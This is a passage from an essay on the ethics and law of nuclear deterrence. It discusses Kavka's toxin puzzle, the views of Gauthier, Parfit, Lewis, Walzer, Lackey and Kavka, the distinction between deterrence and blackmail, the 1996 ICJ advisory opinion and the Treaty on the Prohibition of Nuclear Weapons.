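In 1983 Kavka published a puzzle that raises this difficulty without involving war or morality, which Gauthier retells in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). A wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes then that you sincerely intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, so you can't expect to fool him. By eight o'clock you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that.

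The reward gives you a strong reason to *intend* to drink, but in the morning you will have no reason to drink. If you know that you are rational, you expect to leave the glass alone, and you can't sincerely intend to do what you are sure you won't do. A larger reward wouldn't help, because people form intentions by finding reasons for the act, and the reward is only a reason to have the intention.

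Deterrence has the same structure, with safety in place of the money and retaliation in place of the toxin. If Kavka is right, a rational leader can't simply decide to have the intention that would protect her country. But she might still be able to rationally arrange a retaliation that she couldn't rationally intend to carry out. MacIntosh points out that you could easily drink the toxin tonight if drinking it earned you the million. Similarly, a leader could press a button that started an automatic retaliation system, because pressing it would itself reduce the risk of attack.

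Philosophers disagree about whether a fully rational person can form and keep a deterrent intention while knowing that it would be irrational to act on it. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, argues that one can, though he describes the opposite view as perhaps the dominant one. Kroon and Lewis both regard retaliation in these cases as irrational, so their views give a leader the same advice once deterrence has failed.

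Gauthier's solution is to drink the toxin. He imagines you spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight. If that were the only way to convince the scholar, a million dollars would be worth the discomfort. Deciding to drink and getting a good night's sleep would be better still. Gauthier thinks it mad not to be the sort of person who would drink. If a theory implies that rational people can't collect the money, it makes rationality an obstacle to their aims, and he takes that as a sign that the theory is wrong.

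### Why Gauthier changed his mind

Someone who drinks the toxin ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having neither, whereas someone who carries out a failed nuclear threat ends up worse off than if she had never made it. In 1994 Gauthier based a narrower theory on this difference and withdrew his defence of nuclear retaliation.

His new test applies when the time comes to act on a commitment. The agent asks whether she will be better off carrying it out than she would have been if she had never made such a commitment. If so, it is rational to carry it out, even if breaking it would now be better still. If not, she should do whatever is now best.

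Promises of help usually pass this test. Suppose a farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help with the first harvest only if the farmer sincerely promises to help with the second. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. Once his neighbour has helped him, returning the help takes work and gains him nothing, but he still ends up better off than if he had harvested alone. He should therefore keep his word, and because he can see this in advance, he can give it sincerely.

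Carrying out a failed threat usually leaves the threatener worse off than if he had never made it. Suppose that two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. The one who lives farther along proposes to stop contributing, since the other will have to maintain most of it anyway. The other threatens to let the lane fall apart. If the threat fails and the farmer who made it carries it out, he has no usable lane. Had he said nothing, he would still have a lane, though he would be paying for it alone. The same is true in the nuclear example. Retaliating leaves the leader with 0. Had she not intended to retaliate, she could have expected 0.90, and would have had 0.5 even if the enemy had attacked.

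Assurances and threats differ in what the agent has learned by the time she must act on them. She has to honour an assurance after it has worked and the other side has helped, but she has to carry out a threat after it has failed. In 1984 Gauthier argued that the leader should look back at her original reasoning and stand by it if it had been sound. He now thinks this ignores what she has learned from the attack, which is that making the threat turned out to be a mistake, however reasonable it was at the time.

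The new test also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help has an 80 percent chance of being worth 8 to him and is otherwise worth nothing, while going without help is worth 5. An unconditional promise to return the help is therefore worth 6.4 on average. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so by his own test he would break it. A neighbour who can foresee this will refuse to help.

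To recover some of these cases, Gauthier lets agents adopt policies. A firm may announce that it will retaliate whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating once may cost more than it brings in, but the firm can still be ahead overall because the policy has discouraged other price cuts. Suppose the policy has saved the firm 90, and carrying out one failed threat costs 30. The firm is still 60 better off than with no policy, so it should retaliate.

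A policy of carrying out failed threats can't make it rational to carry out what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. A single failure would do more harm than all the good the policy had done or could be expected to do. The leader would then do better to break the policy, and because she knows this beforehand, she can't sincerely adopt it. Gauthier now advises against retaliating after a threat of this kind fails. He accepts that a rational leader may therefore be unable to make a threat that would have saved her country.

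His conclusion doesn't cover every nuclear threat. It might be rational to carry out a failed threat of a limited strike if the policy of making such threats had brought large benefits and carrying it out would not destroy the country that made it. Much would depend on whether the strike could stay limited.

### Parfit's coconut

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argues against the idea that an act is rational because it comes from a useful disposition. He imagines two people on a desert island, each able to see what the other is really like. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb unless the other obeys. The second can avoid slavery only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he receives a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for the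 second to refuse and die.

Gauthier later required that a person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit changed the story to meet this requirement. In the new version, ignoring threats once saved the man's life, so the disposition has benefited him on balance, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. He only has to hand over the coconut to survive and be free. It is very hard to believe that he should refuse because the disposition was useful in the past.

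The example also raises a problem for Gauthier's policies, although Parfit finished the essay in 1994 and was not responding to "Assure and Threaten". Suppose that a policy of nuclear retaliation had once prevented a war that would have wiped out the country. When the policy failed, the country might still have gained more from it than it would lose by retaliating. The test would then seem to favour a pointless strike because of a success decades earlier. Gauthier avoids this result only by assuming that the final disaster outweighs all the earlier benefits.

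Parfit's other main example comes from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees this and realises that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If the robber is already convinced, burning them achieves nothing. Gauthier has to call the burning rational because it results from a useful state of mind, whereas Parfit calls it an unwelcome side effect.

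This also gives Parfit an answer to Gauthier's claim that a deterrent policy *requires* retaliation. Only the intention to retaliate is necessary for the policy to succeed, since nobody retaliates when deterrence works. A leader can accept the policy, knowing that it may lead to a terrible act, without having to approve of the act.

The fact that a leader might be safer if she *believed* that retaliation was rational doesn't support Gauthier's view either, because a useful belief can be false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, they would have a reason to acquire the belief, but wearing a bow tie would still have no bearing on whether an act was rational. Parfit's leader should therefore hold back after a failed threat. If her training or temperament makes her unable to do so, that may partly excuse her, but it doesn't make the launch rational.

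### Changing one's aims first

MacIntosh agrees that a leader who wants to minimise harm has no reason to retaliate. But he argues that this aim itself gives her a reason to replace it before the attack. Her new aim should be to minimise harm unless the enemy attacks and, if it does, to retaliate above all else. This reverses her ranking of the two worst outcomes. An enemy who can see the change will expect her to retaliate, because that is what she would most want if attacked. If the attack comes, she launches, and at each stage she has done what best served her aims at the time.

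Lewis had considered a simpler version of this idea, in which you would have to implant a desire to carry out an intention in order to implant the intention itself, and carrying it out would then satisfy that desire. He objected that the act would be rational only in a minimal sense, because it would still frustrate your other desires. This objection does not apply to MacIntosh's leader, who revises all her preferences together so that nothing she still cares about outweighs revenge.

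The revision also deals with what MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, calls the reversion problem. If a leader changes only her way of making decisions, her original aims give her a reason to change back as soon as the threat has failed. Changing the aims themselves removes that reason. MacIntosh thinks the reversion problem also undermines Gauthier's newer theory, because a farmer who has received help would do best to change back before returning it.

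He also argues that Gauthier's 1994 theory has contradictory implications. Suppose a leader could arrange for someone to brainwash her into wanting revenge. Under the theory, she should do so because it would make her country safer, but she also should not because it would give her an intention that the theory classes as irrational. In the running example, a leader who can't threaten has to accept 0.90 when 0.95 is available.

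MacIntosh says that it can be rational to give up a desire in order to satisfy it. He imagines someone who will give you a thing you badly want only if you come to want *not* to have it. He reasons that you wanted to have the thing, not to enjoy having it, so changing your mind can get you what you wanted. People who make wills similarly want their families to inherit money, though they won't be there to enjoy the result.

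His proposal is coherent, but it shows at most that a leader with ordinary aims might have reason to become someone with terrible aims, which is close to the self-corruption that Kavka described. It doesn't show that she should retaliate while her aims are still ordinary. She would also need a way to change what she wants most, and recognizing that the change would be useful isn't enough to bring it about. The launch would still be the worst possible outcome by the values that led her to make the change.

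### What a commander would know

Lewis thinks this paradox has little to do with actual nuclear deterrence, because it requires a leader who knows that retaliation would achieve nothing but vengeance, and no real commander could know that.

After a large attack, the president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were. He would know much less about their size, the direction of the wind and how many people were still alive. He could not tell whether famine, disease and disorder would kill the survivors. Surrender might be best, but a counterattack might destroy the enemy's unfired weapons, persuade the enemy to stop, or prevent it from dominating whatever was left of the world. A counterattack might also provoke another attack and kill huge numbers of people for nothing.

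Lewis says it might well be right to launch some kind of counterattack in this situation. By "right" he means the best gamble on the available evidence, not the choice that would turn out best. If you had locked the medicine for an epidemic in a safe and forgotten the combination, it would be right to look for a safecracker, although dialling the correct numbers would work better. His president would therefore launch only if a counterattack seemed to offer the best hope, and only on the scale that served that hope. Missile crews would be right to obey, because the president would probably know more than they did and only his orders could coordinate their actions.

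Kavka and Kenny objected that there must still be a worse threat in the background, to answer an all-out attack on cities with another. Lewis agreed that such a reply could only be vengeance, but he doubted that anyone under attack could recognise an all-out attack as such, since the enemy might still have more missiles to fire. He knew that American war plans included "massive attack options", but he denied that having a plan proves an intention to follow it. Planners produce many options, and even those that nobody means to use frighten the enemy.

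Lewis thinks commanders are wrong if they intend useless revenge, because deterrence doesn't require it. A counterattack aimed only at missiles would still kill vast numbers of people, and the enemy could not be sure that it would stop there. The critical-risk formula supports his view, because an enemy can find even a small chance of such a reply unacceptable.

Kroon, however, thinks real governments did adopt massive retaliation, though perhaps inconsistently, or only as a last resort if more flexible plans failed. Lewis's argument can hold even if Kroon is right, because it also explains why those governments should have intended less. The argument is less secure for threats made to protect allies. Lewis says that credibility is no problem for a deterrent of limited scope, but only that it is "probably" no problem for one that extends further. A president whose own country was still intact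 would know that they had far more to lose by launching.

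## Hostages, risk and the difference between deterrence and blackmail

A president who has secretly decided never to fire, or who follows Lewis and plans no useless revenge, does not intend a massacre. People living near the targets may still have a complaint, because a quarrel between governments has put their lives at stake. Its seriousness depends on how much danger they are in and what the threatening government is trying to get.

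### Babies on bumpers

The theologian Paul Ramsey imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody dies on American roads because every driver finds a baby tied to the front bumper. Ramsey thought this would be no way to regulate traffic even if it worked perfectly, since it makes innocent lives the object of attack and uses them merely to restrain the drivers. Nobody in his story gets hurt, and it is fair to demand that drivers be careful. If the scheme is still wrong, it must be because of what it does to the babies.

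The political theorist Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, objects that the babies are captives, like the civilians whom German officers forced to ride on military trains in the Franco-Prussian War to deter sabotage. People threatened by nuclear weapons, by contrast, are "hostages who lead normal lives". Walzer argues that deterrence does not directly violate their rights, because it neither injures nor confines them. The psychologist Erich Fromm had predicted that constant danger would make people frightened and callous, but Walzer saw no evidence of this. McMahan counts psychological damage among the present harms of deterrence, along with the poverty that military spending leaves unrelieved, but he thinks the main victims of deterrence are the people who would die if it failed.

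If so, it matters little whether they notice the threat. A drunk driver who speeds past a house at night may do the sleeping family no harm, but he has still risked their lives. Suppose instead that the babies on the bumpers are dolls, and only the police know. The drivers are just as careful, and the police have deceived them, but no child has a complaint. This suggests that the hostage objection is mainly about danger. In this sense, a state has hostages only if it might fire, and then it has them even if they live contentedly.

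Walzer compares nuclear deterrence to a government that tries to prevent murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. He would condemn that policy for its commitment to murder, even if nobody ever died. On this view, the hostage objection is again an objection to wrongful intentions.

The hostage-taker in the example also threatens one person in order to control another, and this feature doesn't depend on intention. Steven Lee's *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence* (1985) helps explain why nuclear deterrence has the same form. Lee describes deterrence as working by punishment rather than by blocking an attack. A missile defence would have to be almost 100 percent effective to protect cities, and he did not expect that. Governments that can't shield their own people therefore try to keep them safe by endangering the other side's population.

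Ramsey hoped a state could deter without taking hostages by aiming only at military targets and relying on the enemy's fear for the civilians who would die nearby. Walzer replies that this fear is unlikely to deter unless the expected deaths are far out of proportion to the value of the targets, so the state still depends on deaths it claims not to intend. By Dworkin's test, too, such a threat works by endangering civilians.

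Some defenders of deterrence argue that these civilians are not wholly innocent. Kavka thought Soviet civilians were partly responsible for their government and so partly liable to be threatened. Shue (1985), in *Conflicting Conceptions of Deterrence*, rejects this because hardly any of them had a say in what their dictatorship did, and many were children. Dworkin adds that no theory of collective guilt could cover people in other countries, who might die from fallout or nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause.

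In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) counted five states practising nuclear deterrence, which together had about a third of the world's population. The other two-thirds bore some of the risk and could impose none in return. Kavka had compared such risks to those that cars impose on people who don't drive. Lackey supposes that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States and that American drivers kill 20,000 people a year. Driving would take 10,000 years to kill as many, so deterrence is as safe for outsiders as driving only if the chance of nuclear winter is no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. Lackey doubts that anyone believes the system could last 10,000 years without a catastrophe. His comparison leaves out any wars that deterrence prevents, which might also have killed outsiders.

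### Supreme emergency

Walzer thinks nuclear deterrence is immoral but that governments may practise it anyway. He bases this exception on the idea of a "supreme emergency", a phrase Winston Churchill used in 1939. He thinks a government may override the rights of innocent people only when a danger is both close and unusually horrifying, so an imminent but ordinary defeat would not be enough.

In Walzer's view, Britain met both conditions between the summers of 1940 and 1942. Nazi armies were winning everywhere, and bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon against Germany. Their crews had to fly at night and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city. A 1941 study found that only a third of the aircraft that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Walzer regards the bombing of German cities as a crime, but he thinks a leader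 who had looked for every alternative might have had to commit it.

Walzer argues that any country with a nuclear-armed enemy is in a similar position. An army that obeys the rules of war may be at a disadvantage, but it can usually compensate in other ways. The only defence against an enemy willing to use the bomb, however, is the immoral threat to reply in kind. "We threaten evil in order not to do it," Walzer writes, and he thinks nuclear war would be so terrible that the threat seems defensible by comparison. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* describes this as reluctant approval.

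But Walzer calls this emergency "a permanent condition", which is hard to reconcile with his own rule that the danger must be close. Britain's emergency lasted about two years, while deterrence has continued for decades, including long periods without a crisis. Walzer also relaxes the other condition. Nazism threatened whole peoples with slavery and massacre, whereas his argument for deterrence requires only that a nation would lose its independence and the values that go with it if it surrendered. He accepts that every new pair of nuclear rivals would have the same excuse as the first.

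A defender could reply that the danger is always close, because missiles can arrive within half an hour. But the missiles are ready to fire largely because both governments rely on deterrence, so the policy helps create the emergency that is supposed to excuse it.

Walzer answers that supreme emergency is "never a stable position", and that governments must look for a way out and even take risks to find one. On this view, a government that relied on its weapons and refused every serious chance to reduce the danger would lose its excuse. Nye similarly argues that some risk is unavoidable and that the moral task is to lower it. His 1986 book, *Nuclear Ethics*, set out ten criteria for avoiding nuclear war. According to Sagan in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, these criteria made a conditional acceptance of deterrence easier to defend. Both positions depend on whether the alternatives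 to deterrence would be safer.

### Lackey and Kavka on disarming

In 1982 Lackey argued that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. He estimated that a nuclear war between two armed superpowers would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a nuclear attack on a disarmed United States. If lives matter most, deterrence is better only if it makes nuclear war less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack would be after disarmament. Lackey did not believe that it did.

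The example below uses invented numbers. A two-sided war kills 150 million people. If the state disarms, the worst that can happen is that its enemy attacks or subjugates it, which counts as 10 million deaths. All probabilities cover the same period of several decades.

| Chance of war if the state keeps its weapons | Chance of attack or domination if it disarms | Expected loss, keeping | Expected loss, disarming | Better choice |
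|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 3 million | 1 million | Disarm |
| 2% | 40% | 3 million | 4 million | Keep |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.75 million | 1 million | Keep |

In the first row, disarming makes disaster five times as likely but fifteen times smaller, so disarming is better. Deterrence becomes better if the enemy is sufficiently more likely to exploit disarmament than the state supposed, or if deterrence is sufficiently safer. With a 2 percent chance of war under deterrence, the two policies are equally bad when the chance of attack or domination after disarming is 30 percent.

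Kavka, one of Lackey's critics, thought real governments could not make calculations of this kind because nobody knows the probabilities. He described the choice as one between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a larger risk of a lesser disaster, domination by the rival superpower. The maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, doesn't need probabilities, but it would require disarmament even if the chance of nuclear war were one in a billion. Kavka proposed that people who can rank the chances of two disasters, but not measure them, should choose the policy less likely to end in any disaster. He thought domination after disarmament was more likely than war under deterrence, and concluded that deterrence was permissible.

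Under Kavka's rule, a state in the first row of the table should keep its weapons, because keeping them carries a 2 percent chance of disaster and disarming carries a 10 percent chance. But its expected loss would then be three times as high as if it disarmed. The rule is reasonable when the two disasters are about equally bad, but not when one is far worse than the other.

McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, argues that nuclear war would be far worse than Soviet domination. Most people under Soviet rule found their lives worth living, and a war's survivors would probably live under authoritarian governments in any case. His main reason, though, is that a nuclear war might prevent future generations from existing at all. The worse nuclear war is than domination, the more risk of domination is worth accepting to make war less likely. McMahan concludes only that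 disarming would be better than the American policy of the time. He leaves open whether a minimal arsenal, meant solely to deter nuclear attack, would be better still.

He also concedes that the argument might fail if deterrence were already very safe, because disarming could then do little to reduce the risk of war and would make domination much more likely. He thought there was a significant chance of nuclear war within about thirty years. His reasons included false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and missiles accurate enough to tempt each side to strike first. The thirty years have passed without a nuclear war, but this is weak evidence that he was wrong. If the risk had been 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through thirty years would still have been about three in four.

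According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Often nobody knows whether a measure such as cutting arsenals would make things better or worse. Statistics on past crises can't settle the matter either. This is a serious problem for Lackey, who needs to know roughly how much larger one of the two probabilities is than the other. Kavka needs to know only which is larger, but ranking them still relies on intuition.

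Lackey's disagreement with Kavka is partly about these estimates. *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* (Lackey, 1986), a review of Kenny's book, describes a machine that would be certain to retaliate but would cut the chance of a nuclear attack from 90 percent to 10. Lackey says many would think it permissible to build the machine if there were no other way to reduce the risk this much and retaliation would not kill substantially more people than an attack on an undefended country. He criticises Kenny for comparing the worst outcomes of each policy and neglecting how likely they are.

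### The same threat with a different demand

Lackey and Kavka both discuss threats meant to prevent an attack or domination. Suppose a government makes the same threat to force a neighbour to hand over a province, with the same missiles aimed at the same city and the same chance of firing. Most people would call this blackmail and consider it much worse, although it puts the city in no more danger.

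Blackmail differs from deterrence most obviously in that its demand is unjust. Kavka's defence of deterrent intentions applies only when people would otherwise probably suffer serious injustice, so it doesn't cover a government that is trying to commit one. An unjust demand can make a threat wrong even when the threatened act might be permissible. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (1999), the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein describes a woman named Abigail who wants a job and threatens to tell Burt's wife about his affair if he applies for it. Finkelstein calls this threat clearly unjustifiable, though telling the wife might be permissible.

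The distinction between just and unjust demands differs from Schelling's distinction between deterrence and compellence. A threat to make an invader leave is compellent, but the demand is just. A government that is massacring a minority might threaten anyone who tries to rescue them, which is deterrence used to protect a crime. If justice is what matters, a threat is not morally better merely because it is meant to keep the other side where it is.

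Deterrence and blackmail may also differ in the baseline from which the parties measure harm. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, describes a case in which Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 by pressing a button, at a cost to herself of $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob pays, both end up better off than if she presses it, as in an ordinary trade. But if Alice were simply looking after her own interests, she would by default leave the button alone, so Bob is paying to keep what he already had. Similarly, a country facing nuclear blackmail has to give something up to regain the safety it had before the threat, while a country that a rival deters from invading can stay safe by not invading.

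This captures much of what people dislike about blackmail, but the two sides may disagree about the baseline, as when one has occupied land that the other claims. Some threats to make someone worse off than the default are also unobjectionable. The essay gives the example of laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. A selfish person would by default walk past, so on a strict reading these laws are extortion, but most people benefit from them. The essay therefore explains our attitudes to different threats by their effects. Rewarding extortion encourages more of it, whereas proportionate retaliation can make cooperation safer. That is a strong reason to condemn nuclear blackmail, because if it regularly won territory, every vulnerable state would have a motive to build a bomb.

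Neither ground changes who is in danger. A child in the targeted city did not choose the government's policy, whether that policy is to invade a neighbour or to refuse an outrageous demand. Ramsey's example shows that a just demand doesn't remove the hostage objection, since careful driving is a reasonable demand. But a just demand can provide something to weigh against the danger. A government deterring a nuclear attack can argue that it is preventing millions of deaths, perhaps including deaths on the other side. A government that uses nuclear threats to gain a province imposes the same danger in order to commit a further wrong. Walzer's supreme emergency would not excuse such a government either, because it is not resisting anything.

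A blackmailer who justified a nuclear threat by its results would also need the threat to work, and the data on compellent threats show no advantage for nuclear-armed states. Justifying deterrence by its results likewise requires that deterrence work, but evidence on that is missing either way.

### Threatening more force than one may use

A just demand doesn't justify every threat. Finkelstein suggests that a parent probably may not threaten a severe beating to make a child go to bed, even if the parent would never carry it out. But she thinks people may sometimes threaten more force than they would normally be permitted to use. Under the old common law, police could order a suspected felon to stop and shoot him if he ran. The US Supreme Court has since limited this to suspects whom officers have good reason to think dangerous. Killing someone the law presumes innocent just to stop him from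 running would ordinarily be excessive, but Finkelstein thinks the officer may still threaten it and may in some cases carry it out. She asks whether the earlier threat can make the shooting permissible.

The legal scholar Larry Alexander thinks it can, as long as the threat aims to prevent a wrongful act and the wrongdoer has been warned. He reasons that if people may make such a threat, they may set up a machine to carry it out, and if a machine may carry it out, so may a person. Alexander accepts that a town could then install an automatic gun to shoot people who walk on the courthouse lawn, provided it put up enough signs. Finkelstein takes this as a reason to seek a narrower theory. She also rejects the defence that shooting one suspect discourages others from running, because that defence uses him as an example without justifying what happens to him.

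She assumes that nobody can bluff for long in a public practice, since people would notice that the police never shot. If that is right, a government may adopt such a practice only if it may also carry out the threats. She tries to justify some of these threats by extending Gauthier's theory of when it is rational to keep a promise. Gauthier excluded apocalyptic threats, so her approach is unlikely to justify all-out nuclear retaliation.

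Finkelstein mentions a commander who threatens an enemy with disproportionate retaliation, but in her police and property cases the person at risk can avoid the harm by obeying, which, as Dworkin pointed out, civilians in a targeted city can't do. Finkelstein's reasoning might support a threat of excessive force against an invading army far from any town, but it gives much less support to a threat against the country the army came from.

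### When both sides think they are defending

Governments judge their own demands, and in a dispute like the one over Crimea both sides can sincerely believe their threats are defensive. A rule that allowed nuclear threats only in defence of one's own territory would therefore restrain neither government.

Outsiders can sometimes correct a state that presents blackmail as deterrence. Few governments recognised Russia's 2022 annexations in Ukraine, so outsiders had good reason to treat a nuclear threat to keep the land as part of an attempt to take it. In Kashmir, India and Pakistan each claim land that the other holds, and they have no agreed border. A nuclear threat there could be deterrence under one country's claim and blackmail under the other's, and it would endanger the same cities in either case.

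## What courts, treaties and churches have said

Governments tend to judge their own threats leniently, so countries without nuclear weapons have asked a court and several treaty conferences to judge those threats. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the starting point in law, forbids the "threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence, so a government can break the law with a threat alone. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. Neither article mentions particular weapons, and diplomats signed the Charter three weeks before the first nuclear test.

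### The 1996 opinion

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The question grew out of a campaign by lawyers, doctors and peace groups, according to Peace and Health Blog's *advisory opinion of the international court of justice on nuclear weapons* (2026). The International Court of Justice (1996) replied with an advisory opinion, which does not bind states.

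The Court held that the threat and use of force "stand together", so if using force in a given case would be illegal, for whatever reason, threatening to use it is illegal too. A state may not, for example, threaten force to take territory from another state or to make it follow a particular political or economic course, which rules out most nuclear blackmail. The Court applied the same reasoning to the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacking civilians and using weapons that cannot distinguish them from soldiers. If a planned strike would break those rules, the threat to launch it breaks them too.

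The Court's rule resembles the wrongful intentions principle, but it applies to what a state signals, not what it privately intends. Dworkin saw nothing wrong with a president who threatens retaliation but has secretly decided never to fire. Under the Court's rule, that president acts unlawfully if the threatened strike would be unlawful.

The Court also noted that no state, even among those defending deterrence, had claimed a right to threaten an unlawful use of force. None of them offered Kavka's defence, that it is right to intend retaliation although retaliating would be wrong. Governments had a practical reason to avoid this defence, since admitting that their planned retaliation would be a crime would give their missile crews grounds to refuse the order and their enemies grounds to doubt the threat.

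### What the judges could not decide

Fourteen judges voted on the Court's answers to the General Assembly.

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| International law does not specifically authorise the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| It does not ban them comprehensively and universally either | 11–3 |
| A threat or use that breaks the Charter's rules on force is unlawful | Unanimous |
| Any threat or use should also comply with the law of armed conflict and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
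| Threat or use would generally break the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot say whether it would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake | 7–7, passed by the president's casting vote |
| States must negotiate in good faith, and conclude, nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

Despite the tie, ten of the fourteen judges considered the threat or use of nuclear weapons at least generally illegal. Seven voted for that finding. Three of the seven who voted against it, Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, evidently thought the Court had not gone far enough, since they had also voted against the finding that no universal ban exists.

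The exception for extreme self-defence is hard to interpret. The Court called nuclear use "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict but thought it lacked the facts to rule out every case. It then cited each state's right to survival. It did not explain whether a state in mortal danger could launch a strike that killed civilians indiscriminately, or only one that spared them. If survival excuses an indiscriminate strike, the exception resembles Walzer's supreme emergency, though Walzer thinks such acts remain wrong. That reading would also clash with the Court's own description of the basic humanitarian rules as "intransgressible".

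The Court also left unclear whose survival counts. Its reasoning described a state using nuclear weapons when "its very survival" was at stake, which would exclude the defence of an ally, but its formal finding referred to the survival of "a State", which might include an ally. The difference matters for extended deterrence, in which a state may threaten nuclear use to protect an ally when its own survival is not at stake.

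The Court avoided ruling on deterrence itself. Some states had argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. The Court accepted that deterrence requires a credible intention to use the weapons, but said its legality depends on the kind of use the state has in mind. Deterrence would be unlawful if the planned strike were aggressive, or if it were defensive but bound to be unnecessary or disproportionate.

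A long-standing practice can also become international law if states follow it because they believe the law requires them to. Opponents of nuclear weapons argued that non-use since 1945 had created such a rule. The nuclear states replied that circumstances that might justify use had never arisen. The Court found no such rule because countries were too divided, and said that continued reliance on deterrence was hampering the emergence of one. By practising deterrence, the nuclear states therefore help prevent it from becoming illegal. The nuclear taboo may still restrain governments, even though the Court did not recognise it as law.

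### The case for a lawful threat

The nuclear states defend their threats as an extension of self-defence. The Charter allows a state to defend itself against armed attack and excludes no weapon. They also argue that some nuclear strikes could respect the law of armed conflict. Britain gave the Court the example of a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas or at troops in a sparsely populated area. If such a strike would be lawful, then by the Court's rule threatening it is lawful too. On this view, a state that warns it may answer an invasion with nuclear weapons is only announcing how it might exercise a right it already has.

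The nuclear states also drew on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which five states kept their nuclear weapons while the other members agreed not to acquire any. They argued that countries that accepted this arrangement also accepted that the five might sometimes use the weapons. In 1995 the five promised not to use them against the treaty's non-nuclear members, though all but China made an exception for a member that attacked in alliance with a nuclear power. The nuclear states argued that such promises would make no sense if every use were already illegal.

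This defence covers less than the nuclear states need. The Court observed that none of them had specified when a limited strike would be justified, or whether it would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. Kenny's point about nuclear depth charges also applies. If an enemy holds back because it fears for its cities, the lawfulness of sinking warships does not justify the threat that deters it.

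The nuclear states also reserved the right to use nuclear weapons against an armed attack on their "vital security interests". That is broader than what the Court left open, which was only their use when a state's survival is at stake. Russia's doctrine on nuclear responses to conventional attack came close to the Court's wording until the 2024 revision, which could cover even the loss of a border region.

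### Treaties that ban the threat by name

Nuclear states have accepted some bans on threats. In a protocol to the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-free zone, five nuclear states promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. Most attached reservations, for instance to cover an attack by a member that had a nuclear power's support.

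The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons allows its members no exception for extreme self-defence, the case the Court left open. Negotiators adopted it in July 2017, and it took effect in January 2021. According to the text in NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), members may never "use or threaten to use nuclear weapons" under any circumstances. They also may not possess them, host another country's, or encourage anyone else to do what the treaty forbids.

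Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons met in Vienna in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and condemned "any and all nuclear threats, whether they be explicit or implicit". That wording covers NATO's standing deterrent as well as Putin's warnings. The members called deterrence a fallacy because it relies on the threat of actually using nuclear weapons.

By December 2026, 75 states had ratified the treaty, including Austria, Ireland, Mexico, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and South Africa, which once built nuclear weapons and gave them up. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and all nine boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Another 46 countries attended as observers, but Japan and the NATO members stayed away, according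 to Jiji Press's Japanese report. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* quotes the conference as again rejecting "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". The conference also urged nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control as they adopt artificial intelligence.

The United States, Britain and France announced on the day the treaty was adopted that they never intended to join it. They said membership was incompatible with deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over seventy years, and that the treaty ignored dangers such as North Korea's weapons. In 2018 they joined Russia and China in arguing that the treaty risked undermining the NPT. The five also denied that it was contributing to customary law, which grows out of state practice.

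That denial matters because a treaty binds only its members, and no nuclear-armed state currently belongs to this one. Its ban on nuclear threats could still bind those states as customary law, but a state that consistently objects while a customary rule is forming can usually escape it. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* accepts that the treaty will not eliminate any weapons by itself but expects it to strengthen the norm against using them. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right that governments fear punishment for nuclear use, a stronger norm would also make nuclear threats less credible.

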